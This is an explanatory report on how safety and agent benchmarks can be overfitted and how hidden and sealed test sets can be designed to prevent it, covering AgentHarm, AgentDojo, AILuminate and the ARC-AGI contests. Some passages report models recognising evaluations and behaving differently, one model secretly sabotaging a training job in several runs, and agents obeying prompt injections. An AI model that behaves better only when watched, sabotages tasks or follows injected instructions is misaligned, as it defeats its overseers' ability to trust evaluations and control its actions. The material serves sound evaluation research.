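AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests that take several steps, allows a cleaner comparison because it has a hidden test set from the same source as its public one. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 harmful behaviours, made four versions of each, and divided the resulting 440 tasks into 44 for validation, 264 for the public test and 132 for the private one. They published results on both test sets for seven models. The harm score is the average share of each harmful task that the agent completed, so a lower score is safer.

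| Model, given direct requests | Harm score, public | Harm score, private | Refusals, public | Refusals, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 65.5% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 64.9% | 22.0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 45.3% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 12.8% | 83.7% | 72.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.7% | 26.1% | 76.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.4% | 15.8% | 85.2% | 66.7% |
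| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 12.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% |

The public tasks were new, so nobody could have tuned these models to them. Harm scores averaged only 1.4 points higher on the private set, but all four Claude models refused 12 to 19 points less often on that set. The two sets therefore differed somewhat from the start, and anyone who finds a later gap between public and private scores should compare it with this baseline before attributing it to tuning.

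The private set is also small, with 132 tasks based on only 33 behaviours. For a model with a harm score of 15%, the gap between its public and private scores has a standard error of roughly 4 to 8 points, depending on how similarly the model treats the four versions of a behaviour. The comparison would probably detect overfitting if developers had tuned a model to score zero on the public tasks and it still scored 15% on the private ones, but it would probably miss much milder overfitting. No such comparison for later models appears to be public.

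Andriushchenko and colleagues never sent the private tasks through a public model interface, where the model's owner could have recorded them. This protects the tasks but limits which models they can test. In August 2026, Google began a pilot that addresses this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a sealed computing environment in which outside evaluators test a Gemini model without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. Developers could still adapt to the results if the evaluators reported them in detail.

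AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, an attack called prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes a live environment with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, which researchers can extend with new attacks and defences. Because there are far more cases than tasks, many cases probably share a task, so the 629 cases are not all independent trials.

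Scores on public safety tests can change quickly. Meta reports that between the April and July 2026 versions of its Muse Spark model, the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 11.9% to 0.7%, and the Agentic Misalignment score fell from 47.7 to 1.1. On a separate prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan, the rate of successful attacks fell from 6.1% to 0.3%, which suggests that the model's resistance to prompt injection improved beyond AgentDojo. Evaluators would need new scenarios to learn how much of the fall in the Agentic Misalignment score reflects a general improvement.

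The largest hidden safety test with a matching practice set covers chatbots, not agents. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which comes from the industry consortium MLCommons and has 24,000 single-message prompts in 12 hazard categories. The organisers drew 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones at random from the same pool. They keep the official prompts secret and hold other prompts in reserve to rotate in and check for overfitting. They also forbid developers to make a system selectively refuse the test's topics, and may permanently ban those who break the rules.

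For a chatbot that fails on 1% of prompts, the gap between its failure rates on the public and hidden prompts would have a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, if the prompts are independent. AILuminate could therefore detect a much smaller gap than AgentHarm could, but MLCommons does not appear to have published one.

Practice tests can also expose developers to prompts used in the official test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* guide describes an online practice test that uses the official evaluator and about half of the full prompt set. If the official test includes that half, a developer who fixed every failure on it could halve the official failure rate without improving the chatbot's behaviour on new prompts.

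MLCommons (2026) expects even its secret prompts to become less useful over time. It cites the BenchRisk framework, in which AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity and the median score across 26 benchmarks was 5. These scores rate a benchmark's protections against ageing and don't measure how far its results have drifted.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026), another chatbot benchmark, compares 14 models' scores on prompts from 2024 and on newly generated ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, scores averaged 0.06 lower on the new prompts. Most models' scores changed little, but DeepSeek V3.2's fell by 0.20 and Kimi K2's by 0.19. Kimi K2 dropped from second place to seventh in a ranking that excludes two models whose providers blocked every prompt.

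Tuning to the old prompts could explain such uneven drops, but so could the design of the new ones. Naphade and colleagues made the new prompts more realistic, added risk categories, and began half of the prompts with an appeal to authority, which may sway some models more than others.

### How scores affect a release

OpenAI uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. When it reported the faults in SWE-bench Pro, it warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

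Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) shows where the two kinds of score are used in such a decision. Meta first tests the model without safeguards. If it can't rule out that the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, it treats the model as high risk. It must then add safeguards and show that they work before release. Muse Spark reached this level for chemical and biological risks. Meta added refusals and monitoring, measured refusal rates of 98.0% and 99.4% on two sets of dangerous requests, and released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

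Understated capability scores and overstated refusal rates both make a release look safer than it is. The first could lead a company to skip safeguards, and the second could lead it to approve safeguards that don't work.

To avoid the first error, Meta aims for "maximum elicitation" in its capability tests, where evaluators try to get the best performance they can. For Muse Spark 1.1, it also tested a variant without refusal training, since refusals can hide a model's knowledge. Developers who tune a harness to elicit capabilities still need new tasks, not used in tuning, to tell whether they have found a general ability or only a way to pass the test.

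Memorised answers can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Meta used MLE-bench to help judge whether a model could speed up AI development. Muse Spark scored 15.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 52.0%, but Gemini and Claude seemed to recall winning solutions in some runs. Their inflated scores would also make Muse Spark look less capable by comparison.

Failures to refuse can also be patched. Outside testers found a handful of ways around Muse Spark's safeguards, and Meta patched most of them before launch. Rerunning those cases would confirm that the patches worked, but only new testing could show how many similar weaknesses remained.

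### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, even if nobody has tuned it to any test. A hidden set may not reveal this, because the model may recognise that those scenarios are tests too. Its public and hidden scores would then be similar, and both would overstate its safety.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models. It distinguishes whether a model can recognise a test from whether recognising it changes the model's behaviour, and argues that different benchmarks measure different aspects of recognition. A low score on one awareness benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model's safety results are reliable.

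The testing organisation Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. In a follow-up, Meta found signs that this recognition had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision. They were mainly external tests with public materials, which may have helped the model recognise them. According to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, Meta reported that the model mentioned being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones.

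Publishing a test can lead models both to overfit to it and to recognise it. Training against the test may make recognition more likely. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on honeypots, or on similar examples, could make a model better at recognising evaluations.

Evaluators can change one feature at a time to separate the two causes. If failures increase on new scenarios in the same style as the old ones, overfitting is the more likely cause. If failures increase when evaluators make the same scenarios more realistic, recognition is more likely.

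Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In the training-job scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the job in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues regard a split this small as weak evidence either way, and a model can also recognise a test without saying so.

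## Designing a community benchmark that resists overfitting

Fresh tasks are the best check for overfitting, but a benchmark soon runs out of them if every submission uses some. Organisers can make them last by dividing their tasks into three sets: an open set for development, a hidden set on which each team gets a few coarse results, and a sealed set that is used once to score finished agents and then published. No agent benchmark appears to do all of this. Organisers have tried parts of it, mainly in the ARC-AGI puzzle contests, and the rest is a proposal based on the theory.

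### Choosing what to hold out

A holdout shows only whether an agent's ability carries over to tasks like those it contains. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) therefore argues that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the holdout should differ from the tasks its developers can see. The paper sorts 33 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and counts how many had a suitable holdout.

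| Level | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | US grade-school mathematics | More tasks of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | Booking a flight | The same task under changed conditions, such as a redesigned website | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | Any task on the web | Kinds of task that developers haven't seen | 3 of 18 |
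| General-purpose | Both web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

The count overstates how many benchmarks have a holdout, because it includes those whose developers only said they intended to add one. Seventeen of the 33 benchmarks had neither a holdout nor a plan to add one.

WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, shows why the level matters. Its leading agent at the time, STeP, scored 35.8%, over 10 points more than the next best. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the current web address. This procedure would fail if the site changed its addresses, but a random holdout would miss the problem because the procedure would still work on new tasks from the same site. STeP's developers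 wanted to build reusable procedures for tasks known in advance, but someone choosing a web agent from the leaderboard could easily be misled.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games with unexplained rules, has a stricter holdout, with private games that are deliberately harder than the public ones and different in kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that a hidden set of the same type no longer shows general ability, because developers can now prepare a model for a whole type of puzzle by generating and solving millions of similar ones. As evidence, it quotes Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on an earlier version of the benchmark. The model used ARC's colour code although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

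The same developers hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games and then tested the harnesses on the other public games. On one of these, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with and without it. The harness therefore helped on at least one game it wasn't built for, although *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains from specially built harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. An average over a few games would depend heavily on which ones the organisers had picked.

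If scores on a benchmark of bug fixes or terminal tasks should apply to unfamiliar software projects, organisers should keep all tasks from the same project in one set. If the scores should apply only to more work on the same projects, organisers can assign tasks to sets at random.

### Ten thousand scores on 100 hidden tasks

Hiding tasks protects against overfitting only while the organisers report few results. In ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC benchmark, a solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The organisers used the same 100 private tasks from 2019 for the live leaderboards of four contests. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on those tasks by 2024.

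On 100 tasks, even a single agent fixed in advance can have a measured score up to 13.6 points from its true score at 95% confidence. If all 10,000 entries had been fixed in advance, the limit would be 25.4 points. The general bounds give no useful limit for entries that built on earlier scores. Chollet and colleagues call this a significant risk of overfitting because each score could reveal a little about the hidden tasks, but they don't estimate how much overfitting occurred.

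The organisers changed the system when they introduced ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks: a "semi-private" set for the live leaderboard and a private set for final scores. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the contests, announced that it would report private scores only once, after the contest closed. It also promised changes to the live scores that would make data mining harder.

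The 2026 contest keeps this division. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), each submission runs offline on four graphics processors for up to 12 hours and attempts both hidden sets. The paper could give only semi-private scores in November because the private ones weren't yet available. In December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a live leaderboard score of 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Such an agent's private score will be a better guide to its ability, because nobody could tune the agent to it during the contest.

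The new system should limit adaptive overfitting much better than the old one, but with 120 tasks, a single agent's score can still be off by up to 12.4 points. The private set also isn't strictly single-use, since the 2025 and 2026 contests both appear to draw on it, though two rounds reveal far less about it than thousands of live scores would.

Many ARC results are never checked against private tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that only 13 of 66 papers reported both public and private scores. In those 13, scores dropped by 10–20% on the private tasks.

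### Three sets of tasks

The open set comes with its graders and reference solutions, and developers can run it as often as they like. Newcomers use it to learn the format, and anyone can look for faulty tests. Scores on it shouldn't count towards a ranking. To show why, the ARC-AGI-3 developers released a harness that replays human moves and scores 100% on every public game.

The hidden set lets a team check whether its progress is real. Only the organisers run agents on it. Each team gets a fixed number of evaluations, for example 12 per period, and learns only whether its new agent beat its previous best by a set margin. This is a version of the Ladder mechanism with a minimum step and one bit of feedback per evaluation.

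Before its twelfth submission, a team has received at most 11 bits of feedback. With 738 hidden tasks, the bit-counting bound limits the error in the twelfth score to 8.8 points at 95% confidence. The limit would be 15.9 points if the organisers reported scores to the nearest 5 points, and 22.7 points if they reported exact scores.

These limits assume that the team learns nothing about the hidden tasks from anyone else. The organisers would therefore have to keep hidden-set results off the public leaderboard during the period and give each team only one budget, even if it has several accounts.

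The organisers rank agents by their scores on the sealed set, whose tasks have never supplied feedback. Each team submits one finished agent before a deadline, and the organisers run all the agents on these tasks. They then publish the scores, tasks, graders and logs together, move the used tasks to the open set, and replace them with new ones.

ARC Prize tried a small version of this in a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3. Private games determined the final ranking and were to become public once submissions closed. But there were only three private games, and the organisers chose which agents to test partly by their public scores.

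Software benchmarks have also begun to hide most of their tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports results on 100 programming tasks, 24 public and 76 hidden, and its developers plan to retire public tasks periodically. But the main score averages all 100. If a team gained 20 points on the public tasks by tuning its agent to them, its main score would rise by 4.8 points, more than the 3.6 points that separate the top two models.

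Reporting separate public and hidden scores would avoid this, but could reveal only severe overfitting. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, which gives partial credit, the leading model's task scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points. The gap between its averages on 24 public and 76 hidden tasks would therefore have a standard error of about 5.6 points, so a gap of less than 11 points could easily be due to chance.

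### How many tasks each set needs

Teams finish their agents before the sealed set produces any results, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. For a single finalist, 738 tasks are enough to keep the error in its measured score within 5 points at 95% confidence. For 20 finalists, 1,337 tasks are enough to keep all their errors within that margin at the same confidence.

The inequality is conservative because it holds for any true score. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 5 points with only 369 tasks.

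Detecting overfitting takes more tasks, because both scores in the comparison are uncertain. For an agent with a 60% success rate, each result has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The gap between its scores on n open and n hidden tasks has a standard error of

√(0.48/n).

A measured gap of 5 points is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which requires 738 tasks in each set. This number matches Hoeffding's figure only by coincidence.

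But with sets of this size, the organisers would miss a true 5-point gap about half the time, because chance would often shrink the measured gap. They would need about 1,500 tasks in each set to detect it four times out of five.

| Tasks in each set | Maximum error, one agent | Maximum error, 20 agents | Smallest significant gap | True gap detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 18.3 points | 13.6 points | 19.4 points |
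| 250 | 8.6 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 12.3 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 738 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 1,500 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The figures hold only if tasks are independent. With four tasks per contributor and a correlation of 0.3 between them, as in the Terminal-Bench example, 738 tasks would give only as much precision as about 388 independent ones. Limiting the number of tasks per contributor would help but would require recruiting more contributors.

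### Using frozen agents to measure difficulty

An agent may score higher on the open set than on the hidden set simply because the open tasks are easier. Randomly assigning tasks to the two sets makes large differences in difficulty unlikely, but organisers can't rely on this when they collect the sets at different times or deliberately make the hidden tasks harder, as in ARC-AGI-3.

Benchmark maintainers can measure the difference in difficulty between the open and hidden sets with frozen agents, which developers finished before either set became public. Since nobody could have tuned these agents to the open tasks, any gap in their scores reflects difficulty or chance. Suppose the frozen agents average 54% on the open set and 50% on the hidden set, while a new agent scores 66% and 57%. Difficulty explains about 4 points of the new agent's 9-point gap, and the other 5 are evidence of overfitting.

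Subtracting the frozen agents' gap can also reduce noise, because agents often pass and fail the same tasks. If a new agent and a frozen one disagree on a fifth of the tasks, an excess of 5 points is significant with 615 tasks in each set. If they disagree on more than about a quarter, the comparison needs more tasks than the simple gap does.

In 2024, ARC Prize ran earlier contest winners on a new semi-private set to calibrate it, according to its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. Chollet and colleagues report that four commercial models, all given the same simple prompt, scored 3 to 7 points lower on the 100 semi-private tasks than on the 400 public ones.

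A drop of a few points means more for a model that scores 9% than for one that scores 60%. The simple difficulty model from the ImageNet studies accounts for this. Using the average shift of the four commercial models, it predicts how other agents should have scored on the semi-private tasks.

| Entry | Public score | Semi-private score | Prediction from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber, winner of the 2020 contest | 39% | 17% | 30% |
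| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8% | 47.5% | 53% |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 49% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | 33% |

Chollet and colleagues treated a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting. The entry by Akyürek and colleagues had a gap of 15.3 points, but differences in difficulty could explain nearly 10 of them, and the rest is only about one standard error. icecuber fell further below its predicted score, by about two and a half standard errors. But Greenblatt's agent scored 10 points above its prediction, so the method was clearly imprecise here.

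The four commercial models were a poor reference because they scored far lower than the agents in the table. Their training data may also have included the public tasks, which had been online for years. A better test would use several frozen agents close in ability to the new ones and several hundred tasks in each set.

Keeping an agent frozen is difficult if it depends on a hosted model. While building the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed a model's weights without notice while keeping the same web address. Organisers would so need at least some frozen agents that run on downloadable models. Each sealed round would supply new frozen agents, since all of its finalists predate the publication of its tasks.

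### Rules for submissions

Teams should report how many versions they tried and how many repeated runs they made before submitting. Organisers can't verify these numbers for the open set, but they can count every evaluation on the hidden set and publish the total beside the score.

Organisers should run the agents themselves because, as ARC Prize warns, self-reported results often use different tasks and prompts. A benchmark that compares models needs a common harness, but one that compares complete agents can let teams submit their own harnesses in sealed containers, as long as the organisers control the machines and the grading code.

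A shared harness can still put a model at a disadvantage. In July 2026, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness had discarded its model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that, at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning. Publishing both results shows how much the choice of harness matters, but it also gives a company two chances at a high score, so organisers should decide in advance which result counts for the ranking.

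Agents also need comparable computing budgets. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues compared published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with a plain model that tried again whenever its code failed the example tests. With gradually more random retries, this method was about as accurate as the best agent, and one published agent cost more than 50 times as much. Organisers could limit spending per task and, as a baseline, test a plain agent with the same budget.

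Adding new tasks usually improves precision more than repeating runs. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is ±4.7 points after five runs on each of 100 tasks. The published variation between runs implies that the interval would be about ±5.3 points with one run per task. Running about 126 tasks once each would therefore have given the same precision with a quarter of the runs. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how consistent an agent is. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus, although Opus earned full credit at least once on more tasks than Astra did.

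Organisers also need a fixed rule for failed runs. The ExpertCrowd-SWE team excluded and repeated runs that reached the step or output limit, including 27 by Opus. If those 27 runs had each counted as zero instead of an average score, Opus's score would have been about 3.6 points lower, which is its entire lead over GPT-6 Astra. Repeating a run after a server failure is reasonable, but an agent that runs out of steps has usually failed the task.

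The leaderboard should show ties. ExpertCrowd-SWE compared models task by task and found that Opus's lead over GPT-6 Astra could plausibly be anything from −1.4 to 9.7 points. Its seven models fell into four distinguishable groups. Ties don't always form neat groups, because A may tie with B, and B with C, while A clearly beats C. Showing a range of plausible ranks for each agent avoids this problem.

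The final rule is to document how the benchmark reached its scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe:

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- any requirements that the tests assume but the instructions don't mention
- what the organisers did to limit leaks
- how uncertain the scores are
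- a separate score on any part of the benchmark known to be cleaner.

OpenAI reported that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken, and Ganhotra criticises it for not publishing the verdict on each task. The same standard of disclosure would apply to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. To help readers judge adaptive overfitting, a benchmark's public record should also list who wrote each task and how many hidden-set evaluations each team used.

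Such a record would be more complete if teams had to publish their code before receiving official private scores, as the ARC contests began requiring in 2025. In 2024, the team with the highest private score, MindsAI, kept its method secret and gave up its claim to a prize. Under the new rule, teams could no longer wait for their official private scores before deciding whether to share their code.

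### Running fewer tasks for routine checks

Organisers don't need to run every hidden task each time a team checks its progress. Ndzomga's filter, which keeps only tasks of medium difficulty, cut the number of tasks by 44–70% across several benchmarks while largely preserving the rankings. This was still true when the agents being ranked used unfamiliar harnesses or came later than the agents used to choose the tasks.

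Reduced sets predicted agents' rankings much more reliably than their actual scores. The best methods achieved rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 across the test conditions, but the share of variation in full scores they predicted fell from 90% in the easiest test to 65% with unfamiliar harnesses and 54% with random splits. A reduced set can therefore help rank agents, but it is a poor basis for measuring a public-hidden gap, which depends on the scores themselves.

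Even for rankings, the result is less reassuring near the top of the leaderboard. In the hardest test, the best method ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. The other 10% are probably mostly pairs with similar scores, which matter most on a close leaderboard.

Smaller sets are also easier to overfit. If the organisers used only 300 of the 738 hidden tasks for the 12 one-bit checks, the limit on the error would rise from 8.8 to 13.7 points. Ndzomga recommends occasional full runs, for instance to monitor drift, and the sealed round would serve this purpose in the three-set protocol.

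### Which parts organisers have tried

| Measure | Who has tried it | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Separate hidden sets for live and final scores | ARC Prize, since 2025 | How much overfitting it prevents |
| Publishing the final tasks after use | ARC Prize, with three games | Whether a community can replace hundreds of tasks |
| Query budget with one-bit feedback | Bertran and colleagues, with AI research agents and thousands of examples | Whether human teams accept it and still make progress |
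| Frozen agents as a measure of difficulty | ARC Prize, with 100 semi-private tasks | How precise it is with suitable agents and more tasks |
| Organisers run all agents | Holistic Agent Leaderboard, ExpertCrowd-SWE, ARC Prize | How often the organisers' own harness distorts results |
| Ties based on paired tests | ExpertCrowd-SWE | Whether teams stop chasing tiny gains |
| Audit trail for hidden tasks | Apparently nobody in full | Whether it can be thorough without revealing the tasks |

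### What secrecy costs

Keeping a test set hidden makes its faulty tasks harder to find. Terminal-Bench's users could report faulty tasks because they could read the tasks and graders. The organisers of a hidden set have to find the faults themselves. ExpertCrowd-SWE checked that every grader gave full marks to the reference solution and none to unchanged code. For many of the tasks, it also tested alternative correct solutions and deliberate cheats.

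Outsiders can estimate the remaining error rate from the public tasks if the organisers chose them at random, but 24 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. Even if outsiders found no faults in them, as many as 12% of the hidden tasks could still be faulty. Publishing the hidden tasks after each round would let people check them properly and correct the results, although companies might already have used the scores in advertising by then.

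The organisers also have to be trustworthy, because they could leak tasks to a favoured team or drop tasks after seeing who failed them. To make later changes detectable, they could publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, before the round begins. The hash wouldn't prevent leaks or show that the tasks were fair, so an independent auditor should also inspect the tasks. People who write or review hidden tasks shouldn't work on competing agents.

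Testing a hosted model also exposes the hidden tasks to the model's owner. ARC Prize requires model providers to agree not to retain any data, but outsiders can't easily verify that they comply. The offline ARC contests avoid this problem by excluding hosted models, so they can't measure many of the strongest models. Frieder had to compress an open model of 176 billion parameters to fit the permitted hardware. Google's double-blind pilot may eventually let evaluators test private models on private tasks.

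Replacing the sealed tasks each period probably takes the most work. Only 15% and 22% of candidate tasks made it into two recent benchmarks. At those rates, adding 738 new sealed tasks each period would require about 3,400 to 4,900 candidates. ExpertCrowd-SWE used 39 engineers to produce 100 tasks. The games in ARC-AGI-3 came from a studio set up for the benchmark, and ten people tried each one, so replacing the 55 fully private games would take at least 550 human tests.

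Running the agents adds to the cost. Ndzomga reports a median cost of $3.26 per SWE-bench task on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. At that price, running 20 finalists once on 1,337 sealed tasks would cost about $87,000. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a far more expensive agent, which cost $38.99 per task. At that price, one run of that agent alone on the sealed tasks would cost about $52,000.

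Smaller communities could hold sealed rounds less often or accept less precise results. If two agents get different results on 12% of 250 sealed tasks, their scores would have to differ by about 4.3 percentage points for the organisers to rank one above the other. The top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified are closer together than that, so a community using 250 tasks would have to report similarly close entries as tied.
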